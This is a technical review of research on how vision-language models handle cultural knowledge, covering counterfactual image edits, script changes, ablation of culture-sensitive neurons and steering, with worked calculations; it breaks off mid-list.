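To find out why a trained model gets an answer wrong, researchers change one cue in the image or the question and see whether the answer changes. If a model names a Korean dish correctly only when the person eating it looks Korean, it is relying partly on the person's appearance.

A model can answer wrongly for at least three reasons. It may never have learned the fact (missing knowledge). It may have learned the fact but fail to recall it when given a particular picture or wording (failed retrieval). Or it may rely on a cue that often accompanies the right answer, such as a face or a flag (a shortcut). Changing a cue shows what a model relies on but not how it came to do so, because the experiments don't vary the training. Several of these experiments include LLaVA or Qwen models, but none of the main ones includes Pangea-7B.

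### Replacing the person in the picture

In *When Tom Eats Kimchi*, Kim, Thu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a person's apparent ethnicity affects how models identify the things around them. Their benchmark, MixCuBe, has about 2,500 images of food, festivals and clothing from Azerbaijan, Myanmar, South Korea, the UK and the US. Roughly 500 are photographs from the web. In each, a program marked out the person's features and an image generator redrew that area four times, to show an African, a Caucasian, an East Asian and a South Asian person. An automatic filter flagged poor results, and a human reviewer then checked that the food, clothing or decorations were still intact.

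In one example, a model correctly identified a Cornish pasty from the UK in a photograph with a white boy. When an East Asian girl replaced him, the model called the pasty a large dumpling from China.

The three models, GPT-4o, GLM-4v-Plus and InternVL, were on average 7.6 points less accurate at naming the country for the edited images. For the UK and the US, almost every drop was under 15 points. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by more than 40 points for some combinations of Azerbaijani images and new faces, and its largest drop for a low-resource culture was 58 points. InternVL's accuracy changed least, partly because it was already under 20% in categories such as Azerbaijani food and clothing.

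The larger drops for Azerbaijan and Myanmar make sense if models weigh the person against the object. With invented numbers, suppose that a pasty favours the UK over China by 50 to 1, and an East Asian face favours China by 5 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives:

UK against China: 50 × 1/5 = 10 to 1

Now suppose that a plate of plov, which resembles dishes from neighbouring countries, favours Azerbaijan over India by only 2 to 1, and a South Asian face favours India by 5 to 1:

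Azerbaijan against India: 2 × 1/5 = 0.4 to 1

The face has the same weight in both cases, but it changes the answer only where the model's confidence was already low. A shortcut can therefore harm poorly covered cultures more, even if the model uses it equally for all cultures.

The edits themselves might also lower accuracy. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some artefacts remained after their checks, and that the models may have been trained on the original photographs but not the edited ones. However, when the new person resembled most people in the country concerned, accuracy fell by only 2.0 points, although the generator had redrawn those images too. If a quarter of the edits were of this kind, the rest lowered accuracy by about 9.5 points on average, so redrawing alone seems to explain little of the drop. This comparison is only a partial control, because replacing one Korean person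 with another also changes fewer pixels than replacing a Korean person with an African one.

Poor image generation can lower accuracy. *BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 100 cultural facts using real photographs and two sets of generated images. Average accuracy was 76.3% with the photographs, 74.7% with images from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 55.0% with images from its predecessor. MixCuBe keeps most of each photograph, which should limit this effect. Synthetic images can also be easier than real ones. In *NormViz*, images from the web were the hardest for three of the best models, followed by edited images and then fully generated ones.

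Newer datasets control the edits more tightly. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) changes only the face and instructs the generator to preserve the clothing, pose, expression and background. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) keeps the people the same and changes their religious, national or economic setting, across 59,800 images. In an audit of editing quality by racial group, images of Middle Eastern people scored highest, at 0.910, compared with 0.890 to 0.909 for the other groups. Poor editing is therefore unlikely to explain any unfavourable results specific to Middle Eastern people.

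### Adding misleading flags and landmarks

Irawan, Hanif and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, measured whether models' wrong answers fit the new cue, which a fall in accuracy alone doesn't show. They added a flag or landmark from another country to pictures of 243 dishes, garments and musical instruments, and asked models for the object's name and country of origin.

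Irawan and colleagues edited the images in two ways. The simpler method pastes a small flag or landmark into a corner, at most a fifth of the picture's width and height. In the second, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image redraws the object in a new scene containing the flag or landmark. They rated 130 of the redrawn images for realism and gave them an average of 4.5 out of 5, with garments the least convincing.

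The table gives accuracy at naming the country when the misleading cue came from a nearby country. The last column is the share of wrong answers that named the pasted flag's country.

| Model | Original | Landmark pasted | Flag pasted | Landmark redrawn | Flag redrawn | Errors that follow the pasted flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 66.7% | 63.0% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 37.9% | 75.5% |
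| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4% | 55.0% | 34.1% | 46.0% | 24.2% | 81.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 53.8% | 52.1% | 31.4% | 32.7% | 24.2% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 52.3% | 47.4% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 14.7% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.9% | 38.4% | 8.1% | 26.1% | 5.7% | 94.3% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 25.5% | 23.7% | 7.6% | 13.7% | 7.1% | 63.1% |

Artefacts can't explain the effect of the pasted flags, because pasting a flag leaves the object unchanged. Pasted landmarks, which control for adding something to the picture, did much less harm. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 6.5 points with a landmark and 36.8 with a flag.

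Artefacts are a more serious possibility for the redrawn scenes, but most of the extra errors follow the false cue. When GPT-5 received scenes with the flag of a distant country, it named the wrong country for 53.1% of them, and 41.1% of those errors named the flag's country:

errors that follow the flag: 0.531 × 0.411 ≈ 22% of images

other errors: 53% − 22% = 31% of images

On the original pictures, GPT-5 was wrong 33% of the time, so errors unrelated to the flag did not increase. They probably would have if redrawing had spoiled the pictures of many dishes. With distant landmarks, however, these errors rose to 39%, so redrawing may lower accuracy by a few points.

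Using a flag as evidence can be reasonable. A person who saw an unfamiliar stew next to a flag would probably do the same. The stronger models mostly ignored implausible flags. When the pasted flag came from a distant country, GPT-5 lost 2.2 points and Gemini 1.9, while Qwen3-VL-8B lost 34.5, nearly as many as with a flag from a nearby country.

Qwen3-VL-8B's results also show that the flag can lead the model to name the wrong country even when it recognises the object. On the original pictures, it named the country correctly more often than the object (44.9% against 32.9%). With a nearby country's flag, it named 19.9% of the objects correctly but only 8.1% of the countries, so for at least 11.8% of the pictures it gave the object's name correctly but the wrong country.

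Irawan and colleagues see no significant benefit from longer reasoning, but their GPT-5 results suggest there is some. Pasting a nearby country's flag into the image lowered GPT-5's score by 28 points with minimal reasoning and by 17 with high reasoning. Telling models to judge by the object and not its surroundings helped in some cases but turned at least one correct answer into a wrong one. Training may help more, since *World in a Frame* (2025), which uses 23,000 synthetic images that mix cultures, reports consistent gains from it.

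When GPT-5 was wrong but did not follow the false cue, its most common answers included India (9.1%) and China (6.7%). Both countries were also among the three most common wrong answers for every other model. Kadiyala and colleagues found a similar tendency to guess well-represented countries when the photographs were unaltered.

### The same question in three scripts

Researchers can also keep the image the same and change the question. Comparing English with a local language, as CVQA does, changes the vocabulary and grammar as well as the script. *Beyond 'One Language, One Script'* (Singh, Pawar and Reddiboina, 2026) changes only the script. Punjabi speakers use the Gurmukhi script in India, the Perso-Arabic Shahmukhi script in Pakistan, and Roman letters online and abroad. The paper's benchmark, PuMVR, has 375 multiple-choice questions about images, each written in all three scripts.

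One question shows a large two-headed drum and asks for its name. The options are tabla, dhol, dholki and mridangam, and the answer is dhol. Suppose a model gives the following answers to this question and three others from the benchmark (the results are invented):

| Question | Gurmukhi | Shahmukhi | Roman | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the drum | Right | Wrong | Right | No |
| Festival with a bonfire | Right | Right | Right | Yes |
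| Name of a temple | Right | Right | Wrong | No |
| Name on a café sign | Wrong | Right | Right | No |
| Score | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% |

The model's accuracy is 75% in every script, so it appears to have no preference between them. But a user who switches scripts would often get a different result. The consistency rate captures this:

consistency rate = questions answered correctly in every version ÷ all questions

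This rate can't exceed the lowest of the three accuracies. If errors in the three scripts were independent, the rate would be about 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 42%. If the model failed on the same questions in all three scripts, the rate would be 75%. The table gives some actual results.

| Model | Gurmukhi | Shahmukhi | Roman | Consistency rate | Rate if errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
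| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.9% | 88.5% | 92.3% | 85.6% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 86.7% | 86.9% | 78.1% | 69% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 83.5% | 79.4% | 80.3% | 54.7% | 53% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 71.2% | 63.5% | 61.1% | 41.3% | 28% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 68.0% | 58.4% | 65.1% | 41.3% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2-11B | 62.1% | 45.9% | 60.3% | 27.5% | 17% |

Across ten models, accuracy was on average 7.7 points lower in Shahmukhi than in Gurmukhi. Qwen2-VL-72B had the smallest differences between scripts, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign of more balanced training. But its consistency rate is barely higher than it would be if its errors in the three scripts were independent, so a model can have similar average accuracy in each script and still give very unstable answers across them.

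A low consistency rate can have causes other than script. A model that guesses among four options will be right in all three scripts for only 1.6% of questions. The models also had to copy the chosen option exactly, so some errors may come from writing Shahmukhi rather than reading it. Many of the questions don't need the picture. Without it, GPT-4o got 74.1% right in Gurmukhi and 69.9% in Shahmukhi. Adding the picture raised both scores by 16.8 points, so the gap between the two scripts didn't change.

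Some of the Shahmukhi errors look like failed retrieval. Llama 3.2's accuracy rose from 45.9% to 64.3% with three solved Shahmukhi examples in its prompt. Three examples can't teach a model much about Punjabi drums and festivals, so it must already have had knowledge it wasn't using, or have been answering in the wrong form. But three Gurmukhi examples lowered Qwen2-VL-72B's accuracy in Gurmukhi from 83.5% to 33.6%.

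### The same fact in words and in pictures

BLEnD-Vis tests everyday knowledge from 16 regions, such as what people eat, play and celebrate. Tan and colleagues wrote each multiple-choice question in three forms. In a question about spicy potatoes in Spain, for example, the first form gives the region and asks for the food. The second names the food and asks for the region. The third is the same as the second, but replaces the food's name with a generated picture and the phrase "this food". Each form has 21,782 questions, all in English.

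| Model | Region given, in text | Item given, in text | Item given, as a picture | Both item versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.6% | 63.4% | 92.0% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 61.9% | 57.3% | 86.0% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.1% | 49.1% | 84.9% | 46.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 44.9% | 50.9% | 67.7% | 41.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 41.4% | 46.1% | 63.2% | 37.4% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that models integrate text and images poorly, because on average they answered both item versions correctly only 42% of the time. But the inconsistency runs mostly in one direction. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 46.1% correctly in both versions and 49.1% in text, so when it was right in text it was nearly always right with the picture too:

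0.461 ÷ 0.491 ≈ 94%

Of the questions the model answered correctly with pictures, it answered only 54% correctly in text. Its low consistency rate therefore comes mainly from weak text answers.

Pictures probably help so much because they contain more clues than names do. People eat rice pudding in many countries, so the name alone doesn't identify one. The image generator's prompt included the region, so a picture could also show local crockery or clothing. A model can use such clues to choose the region without knowing anything about the food.

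Agreement between an item's two versions is a worse measure than correctness on both, because agreement also counts repeated wrong answers. LLaVA-1.6-7B gave the same answer to both versions 65.5% of the time, compared with 58.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but 28% of LLaVA's answers were the same wrong answer twice.

Changing the direction of the question lowered average accuracy by only 2 points, from 54.0% to 52.0%, but the effect varied widely by region. Accuracy rose by 12.5 points for the United States and fell by 14.0 for both North Korea and Algeria. The gap between the best and worst regions nearly doubled, from about 22 to 42 points, even though the underlying facts were the same. A model that has to choose a region can fall back on a familiar one, which it can't do when the question names North Korea. Part of a measured cultural gap may therefore depend on the direction of the benchmark's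 questions.

### Giving the model a description

If a model merely lacks information about an object, a description should help. Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues tested this idea in *CROPE* (2024), before they built CulturalBind. They collected 1,060 yes-or-no questions about objects from places where people speak Indonesian, Swahili, Tamil, Turkish or Chinese. A model might receive a photograph of a thavil, a South Indian drum, and have to say whether it shows a thavil and, separately, whether it shows a tambourine. Speakers of the relevant language checked the answers.

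The table compares these results with those on POPE, a similar test of common objects. F1 is a score out of 100 that penalises both missed objects and false alarms. The consistency score gives credit only when a model answers both the "yes" and the "no" questions about an image correctly.

| Model | POPE, F1 | CROPE, F1 | CROPE, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 82.2 | 62.3 | 38.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 85.9 | 64.5 | 41.4 |
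| Qwen2-VL | 86.9 | 74.1 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.2 | 85.1 | 79.1 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4o | 88.7 | 88.9 | 82.5 |

LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 61% of the questions, though "yes" was the correct answer to only 35% of them. It apparently recognised the general kind of object and answered "yes" to any name that roughly fitted.

Nikandrou and colleagues then added the opening summary of the object's Wikipedia page, an example picture, or both. Most open models did worse with the summary than without it, and all of them answered "yes" more often. No open model with these additions beat Llama 3.2 without them.

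One possible reason is that a longer prompt distracts the models. To check this, the team replaced the similar wrong objects with unrelated ones, such as a drink in place of an animal. On these easier questions, the summary helped most models or did little harm, so they could handle the longer prompt. They struggled instead to use the summary to tell similar things apart. Llama 3.2 and two other models, however, got worse on both versions, which suggests that they are sensitive to prompt length.

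People could learn from the descriptions. Participants unfamiliar with the objects scored 73.1 with the summary, 74.5 with the picture and 80.9 with both. The open models all had 11 billion parameters or fewer and date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. But the result suggests that retrieval alone may not fix cultural gaps, because a system could find the right page and still give the wrong answer.

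### Missing knowledge or failed retrieval?

CulturalBind, from 2026, allows a rough estimate of how much each of these contributes. Nikandrou and colleagues divided its concepts into those a model could describe from the name and those it couldn't, then measured recognition for each group. GPT-5.2 could describe 90.5% of the concepts. It recognised 41.0% of those from a picture, and 18.8% of the rest:

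described but not recognised: 0.905 × (1 − 0.410) ≈ 53% of concepts

neither described nor recognised: 0.095 × (1 − 0.188) ≈ 8% of concepts

For Qwen3-VL-4B, the figures are about 32% and 37%. Missing knowledge therefore accounts for about half of its recognition failures, while most of GPT-5.2's failures look like failed retrieval. Both of GPT-5.2's recognition figures are below its overall score of 44.6%, so this breakdown probably uses stricter marking, which would exaggerate the failures. A model may also be able to describe an object without having learned what it looks like.

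*Tanawpamana* (2026) reports that models locate heritage sites in the Philippines much more reliably from their names than from photographs.

Nikandrou and colleagues suggest a reason why a model can still fail after it has learned to name an object. A language model processes its input in layers, and it may identify what a picture shows only after the layers that look up facts. Most of the editing methods they tested change the later layers, which may be why teaching a model an instrument's name seldom helped it answer other questions about the instrument.

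*NormViz* tests models on social norms by asking whether behaviour is appropriate in a given culture. Models still made many errors when given a text description of the behaviour. The description largely removed the need to recognise anything in a picture, so the remaining errors look more like missing knowledge.

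## Neurons tied to particular cultures

Researchers can study which part of a model produces an answer by ablation, which means switching off some of the model's components to see which answers get worse. Changing the image or the question doesn't show which part is responsible. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, by Zhao, Choenni and colleagues, uses ablation to test whether some neurons matter more for questions about one culture than for questions about others. It covers LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, Pangea-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which differ in their language model, training and the cultures they cover.

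If switching off certain neurons makes a model worse at questions about Kenya, the model was using them to answer those questions. Like the experiments with altered images, this test doesn't show which training data is responsible.

### Counting how often a neuron fires

A VLM's language model is a stack of layers, 28 of them in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Pangea-7B. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Earlier research suggests that models recall facts mainly through the feed-forward part. A neuron, in this study, is one unit of that part. It computes a single number for each token:

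activation = SiLU(h · w), where SiLU(x) = x ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here h is the vector for the token and w is the neuron's list of weights. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. The layer multiplies the activation by a second number, and the product determines how much the neuron adds to the token's vector.

A neuron fires on a token if its activation is positive. Zhao and colleagues ran each model on CVQA, kept the questions it answered correctly and calculated every neuron's firing rate for each cultural group g:

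P(g) = tokens for g on which the neuron fires ÷ all tokens for g

The tokens include pieces of the image as well as words. An image usually has many more tokens than a short question, so the rates probably depend mostly on the pictures. For example, a neuron with a high rate for Norway might simply respond to snow.

### Four ways to choose neurons

Zhao and colleagues compared four rules for choosing 1% of the neurons for each group:

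- Activation probability (LAP) takes the neurons with the highest P(g), even if they fire just as often for every other group.
- Activation probability entropy (LAPE) divides a neuron's rates by their sum, so that the resulting shares p add up to 1, and calculates −sum of (p × log p). The result is 0 for a neuron that fires for only one group and highest for one that fires equally for all. From the neurons with low entropy, the rule takes those that fire most often for g.
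- Mean activation difference (MAD) takes the neurons for which P(g) is furthest from the neuron's mean rate across all groups, in either direction.
- Contrastive activation margin (ConAct), which Zhao and colleagues introduced, assigns each neuron to the group with its highest rate. The neuron's score is that rate minus the second-highest one.

Suppose that four neurons have the following firing rates, which are invented, and that each rule has to choose one neuron for Japan.

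| Neuron | Japan | South Korea | Kenya | Brazil | Entropy | Distance from mean | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 90% | 90% | 88% | 1.39 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 10% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0.57 | 7 | 9 |
| C | 70% | 65% | 5% | 5% | 0.94 | 34 | 5 |
| D | 52% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1.28 | 24 | 32 |

LAP selects neuron A, which fires on nearly everything. Entropy alone selects B, which fires so rarely that switching it off may change very little. MAD selects C, although C is almost as active for South Korea as for Japan and might respond to something the two countries share, such as chopsticks. ConAct selects D, which has the largest gap between its activation for Japan and its activation for the next-highest country.

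To keep neurons like B out of LAPE's selection, Zhao and colleagues required a neuron's highest firing rate to exceed 95% of all the rates measured. This threshold leaves mostly neurons that fire very often, few of which are likely to be specific to one culture.

### Switching the neurons off

The researchers used half of the English CVQA questions to find the neurons and the other half for testing. For each of the 25 cultural groups, they set the chosen neurons' activations to zero and measured accuracy on that group and on the other 24. In Qwen2.5-VL and Pangea, 1% is about 5,300 of some 530,000 neurons.

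They also recorded the flip rate, the share of questions on which the model's answer changes. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, 8 answers go from right to wrong, 3 from wrong to right, and 2 from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy falls by 5 percentage points, but the flip rate is 13%.

The table gives the average results for neurons that ConAct selected. Accuracy changes are in percentage points.

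| Model | Accuracy, same culture | Accuracy, other cultures | Flip rate, same culture | Flip rate, other cultures | Flip rate, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −5.52 | −0.64 | 12.6% | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| Pangea-7B | −4.33 | −0.72 | 13.0% | 7.3% | 6.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | −1.39 | −0.63 | 9.6% | 7.6% | 7.0% |

The last column is a control in which Zhao and colleagues switched off a random 1% of neurons. This lowered accuracy by 0.19 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.50 for LLaVA, and changed Pangea's by about 1 point. The number of neurons switched off therefore can't explain the larger drops for Qwen2.5-VL and Pangea. Switching off the random 1% also changed 5 to 7% of answers, so most of LLaVA's 9.6% flip rate is probably unrelated to culture.

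In one example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered a question about a picture of tilgul, an Indian sweet made from sesame seeds and jaggery. It still answered correctly with the random neurons turned off but chose a wrong answer with ConAct's neurons turned off.

The other rules were less precise. With MAD, Qwen2.5-VL lost 4.64 points on the same culture and 1.31 on others. LAP's neurons changed 17% of the model's answers without lowering its average accuracy, so a high flip rate alone is poor evidence that a model has lost cultural knowledge. In LLaVA, LAPE's neurons lowered accuracy by 4.43 points on the same culture and 4.44 on others, so they evidently affect the model's accuracy in general rather than on a particular culture.

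### How far to trust the effect

Many of the groups have only 100 to 150 test questions. If 10 answers out of 100 switch between right and wrong, the margin of error for the net change is:

one group: 1.96 × √10 ≈ 6 questions, or 6 points

average of 25 groups: 6 ÷ √25 ≈ 1.2 points

By this rough estimate, chance can't explain the average drops for Qwen2.5-VL and Pangea. LLaVA's drop of 1.39 points is barely larger than the margin, and the 0.76-point difference between its results for the same culture and for other cultures is within the margin.

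Results for single cultures are much less reliable. In a finer analysis of Qwen2.5-VL, switching off the neurons for Mexico lowered accuracy on Mexican questions by 6.8 points, but switching off the neurons for India's Marathi questions raised accuracy on those questions by 4.0 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that switching off some neurons may remove misleading signals. Chance is a simpler explanation, since a 4-point change is about four questions.

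The evidence for these neurons may also be limited. Pangea correctly answered only 22 of the 101 Japanese questions in the first half of the data, so Zhao and colleagues identified its "Japanese" neurons from those 22. They say only that they split the questions roughly in half. If they put two questions about the same picture in different halves, a neuron that responds to that picture could look like a cultural one.

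The fixed quota of 1% per group limits what the label "culture-sensitive" can mean. ConAct assigns each neuron to at most one group, so if all 25 groups fill their quotas, a quarter of the neurons get this label. Many of these probably fire only slightly more for one group than for the next. Zhao and colleagues don't claim that the neurons are dedicated to a culture.

Their method also does not separate a culture's version of an object from the object itself. *Where Culture Fades* (2025), a study of text-to-image models, tries to do this by comparing prompts containing a noun with prompts that add a cultural description to the noun. It then discards neurons that respond strongly to the noun. The equivalent for a VLM would be to compare Japanese houses with houses elsewhere.

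The random control is also weak, because it uses a single set of neurons drawn from all layers. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, show how misleading a single draw can be. In one test on Qwen3-VL-8B, they forced 100 attention heads, which are components of the model's attention layers, to attend to one picture in a grid of four. They then measured how much more probable the right answer was when the heads attended to the right picture rather than a wrong one. The difference ranged from −0.34 to +0.84 across individual random sets of heads, so a comparison between the heads of interest and only one random set could depend heavily on which set was drawn.

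None of the 12 sets of heads that Kadir and Sonntag had selected for attending to relevant parts of an image did better in this test than random sets from the same layers. But when they stopped heads from attending to the image at all, blocking two of the selected sets did far more damage than blocking any of 250 random sets. When they selected heads separately using two halves of the same data, 96 to 99 of the top 100 matched. Zhao and colleagues report no such check for their neurons.

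The comparison between cultures partly makes up for this. Neurons that ConAct selects for Kenya are a fairer control for Japan than random neurons, because ConAct selects them by the same rule as the Japan neurons and the two sets differ mainly in culture. The gap between −5.52 and −0.64 is therefore better evidence than the comparison with random neurons.

### Which layers, and what the study leaves out

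Zhao and colleagues are not fully consistent about where the neurons are. They describe concentrations in the middle and late layers in their introduction, but early and middle layers in their summary. In their detailed results for Qwen2.5-VL, most of the neurons are in the first layer and layers 6 to 8, with few in deeper ones. Some of the variation comes from the selection rule. In LLaVA, MAD selects mainly from layers 15 to 24, while ConAct selects relatively more from the first seven.

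The study covers only feed-forward neurons in the language model. If a vision encoder produces the same vectors for two countries' festivals, analyzing these neurons won't show that the encoder caused the resulting error. The connector and the attention heads could also matter. The questions were all in English, which makes it less likely that a "Japanese" neuron is just one that processes the Japanese language. But using only English also leaves out language as a part of culture, and different neurons may help a model answer questions asked in Japanese.

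Nikandrou and colleagues edited Qwen3-VL-4B to teach it a concept's name. When they changed only the connector, the model named the concept in 25% of other photographs, compared with 63% when they instead changed the last layer of the language model. The language model therefore seems the better place to attach a name to a picture.

### Why LLaVA's result is weaker

LLaVA's instruction data has no dedicated cultural part, so it may have fewer neurons that distinguish between cultures, which could explain its weaker result. But Pangea, despite its cultural data, still showed a smaller effect than Qwen2.5-VL. LLaVA also didn't have less accuracy to lose than Pangea, since their averages on these questions were about the same.

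Differences in architecture could explain the results at least as well as differences in training images. Pangea and Qwen2.5-VL use language models from successive generations of the same family, with the same number of layers, and their neurons have similar distributions across those layers. LLaVA, whose results differed, uses Mistral, an unrelated language model. This pattern could have arisen whatever images the models were trained on.

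Another possibility is that the selection rules suit Qwen models better. The standard deviation of a neuron's firing rate across cultures is larger than its mean for 12.3% of neurons in Qwen2.5-VL, 9.6% in Pangea and 0.03% in LLaVA. In absolute terms, LLaVA's firing rates vary slightly more across cultures than the others', with an average standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for Pangea and 1.5 for Qwen2.5-VL. LLaVA's percentage is apparently low because its neurons fire more often, which may make their firing rates a less useful guide to what they do.

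Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, provide more direct evidence that the rule for choosing neurons matters. They switched off 1% of the neurons in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B and tested the models on ordinary questions about COCO photographs. Switching off neurons chosen by an entropy rule lowered LLaVA's accuracy by 3% of its original value and raised Qwen2.5-VL's by 2%.

Wang, Hu and Jiang then chose neurons by a different rule. They identified the attention heads that mattered most for the task, then picked the neurons whose contribution to the correct answer shrank most when they disrupted those heads. Switching off these neurons lowered accuracy by 27% in LLaVA and 37% in Qwen2.5-VL. LLaVA is therefore not generally resistant to ablation, and a better rule might reveal stronger cultural effects in it too. But the test questions weren't about culture, and LLaVA-1.5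 uses Vicuna instead of Mistral.

Comparing these three models can't show which explanation is right, because LLaVA differs from the other two in its language model, its training data and its neurons' firing rates. One of the LLaVA-NeXT versions built on Qwen would make a better comparison. If its neurons behaved like Qwen2.5-VL's, image data would be an unlikely cause of LLaVA's weaker result. Researchers could also look for the same neurons in Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the text model Pangea was built on, to see whether they existed before any training on images.

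### Culture neurons in text models

Studies of text models have also found culture neurons, but their methods and the locations they report differ. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, applied the entropy rule to texts from six cultures. They then excluded neurons that the same rule linked to a language, which left an average of 57% of the culture neurons. Switching off a culture's neurons made the models worse at predicting text from that culture but had little effect on their predictions for the other cultures. Most of the culture neurons were in the upper layers.

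Persian and Danish had more culture neurons than English, though the models were almost certainly trained on far more English text. The number of neurons specific to a culture is therefore a poor measure of a model's knowledge of it. Neurons that respond to English or American subjects may also be useful for many other texts, in which case an entropy rule would not count them as specific.

Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, tried to reproduce this result with Gemma 3 12B and could not. The neurons that the entropy rule selected had a negligible effect on the model's answers. They argue that firing rates are a poor guide because negative activations also carry information and because many words in a text about a culture aren't cultural. They scored each neuron by its estimated effect on the answer instead:

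score = activation × change in the correct answer's probability per unit of activation

This score approximates how much probability the correct answer would lose if the neuron were turned off. Yamamoto and colleagues subtracted from it the neuron's score on the same items with the question removed and only the answer options left. They also excluded neurons that merely respond to country names.

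Switching off the selected neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on a test of everyday cultural knowledge from 64.2% to 37.9%. When ten random sets of the same size were switched off instead, accuracy averaged 63.6%. On a general language test, switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy only from 75.4% to 72.8%. The effect was less specific to culture in Llama 3.1 8B, which also lost 25 points on a test of common sense. The selected neurons serve many cultures at once. ConAct can't identify such neurons because it assigns each neuron to a single culture. Yamamoto and colleagues also found neurons for individual countries. Switching off Mexico's neurons hurt performance most on questions about Mexico, followed by questions about Spain.

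Both kinds of neuron were mainly in the early and middle layers. Of these studies, only the one by Yamamoto and colleagues connected the neurons with training. They trained Gemma on general language tasks, and its cultural scores fell when they updated only the parts with the most culture neurons but hardly changed when they updated parts without any. Later training can evidently erase cultural knowledge. But the two sets of parts also differed in type and depth, so the culture neurons may not explain the difference in scores.

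### Steering instead of switching off

Steering changes a model's activations as it answers, without retraining it. The usual method calculates a vector from two sets of examples and adds it to the activations in one layer:

steering vector = mean activation on one set − mean activation on the other

new activation = old activation + strength × steering vector

The examples used to compute a vector determine what it represents. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs opposite choices in the same situation and mentions no country, so its vectors represent values. In *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) compared 1,000 ordinary sentences in one language with sentences in other languages, hoping that steering a model towards a language would also help it recall the culture. These vectors represent languages,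 so Mexico and Ecuador shared the one for Spanish.

In Qwen2.5-72B, steering with language vectors improved accuracy on cultural questions by at most 1.5 points for any combination of language and region, and it lowered accuracy for some combinations. Random vectors had almost no effect on average, so the effect was specific to the language vectors, but it wasn't reliably an improvement. The best layer for steering ranged from layer 2 to layer 8, depending on the task and the prompt. By contrast, *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) reports that steering towards local cultural knowledge works best in deeper layers.

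More elaborate methods may do better. *YaPO* (2026) learns its vectors through training instead of averaging activations. Across fifteen cultural contexts, it consistently closed the gap between a model's performance on prompts that name the culture and on prompts that only imply it.

Text models contain cultural information that steering could use. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use Gemma 2 9B's activations to identify which of 22 countries a statement was about, scoring 53.2% compared with 4.5% for guessing. But when a prompt didn't specify a culture, the model overwhelmingly defaulted to an English-speaking one.

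All of these steering studies used text models. In a VLM, a vector that steers towards Japan might make the model more likely to answer "Japan" without helping it recognise what is in the picture.

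## Expert judgements, user studies and evidence of harm

Most cross-cultural tests of VLMs cover facts, such as the name of a dish or the country where a photograph was taken. Other questions are matters of judgement, such as what a painting symbolises, whether a gift would offend or how a picture makes people feel. To test models on these, researchers have to ask people for their answers and decide how to handle disagreement among them.

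### Measuring agreement

Annotators who give nearly every item the same label will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* shows how kappa can mislead. Two raters reviewed 533 of the benchmark's questions. They agreed 99.8% of the time on whether a question was culturally appropriate, and 99.8% of the time on whether its difficulty level was correct. Yet kappa was 0.86 for cultural appropriateness and 0.67 for difficulty.

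The kappa values of 0.67 and 0.86 each correspond to a single disagreement between the raters. Kappa is 0.67 if one rater rejects one question and the other rejects that question plus one more. It is 0.86 if one rejects three questions and the other rejects those three plus one more. When almost every label is the same, kappa depends on a few items.

Researchers also tend to drop items that people disagree about. For *NormViz*, 212 annotators from 16 countries judged 8,456 candidate pairs of images showing social behaviour. Of these, 3,272 passed the checks, which included majority agreement on the labels. Requiring agreement makes the answer key more reliable but excludes customs that people within a country dispute.

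### Meaning and emotion in art

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VULCA-BENCH*, collected 7,410 pairs of an artwork and an expert critique. The eight traditions are Western, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Islamic and Indian art, Buddhist murals, and Russian and European court art from the Hermitage. Western and Chinese works make up 82% of the pairs. Each critique covers five layers, which for a Chinese ink painting of plum blossoms might include:

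1. visual perception: the picture shows plum blossoms;
2. technique: the artist used ink wash;
3. symbolism: the blossoms stand for resilience;
4. history: the artist belongs to the "Four Gentlemen" tradition;
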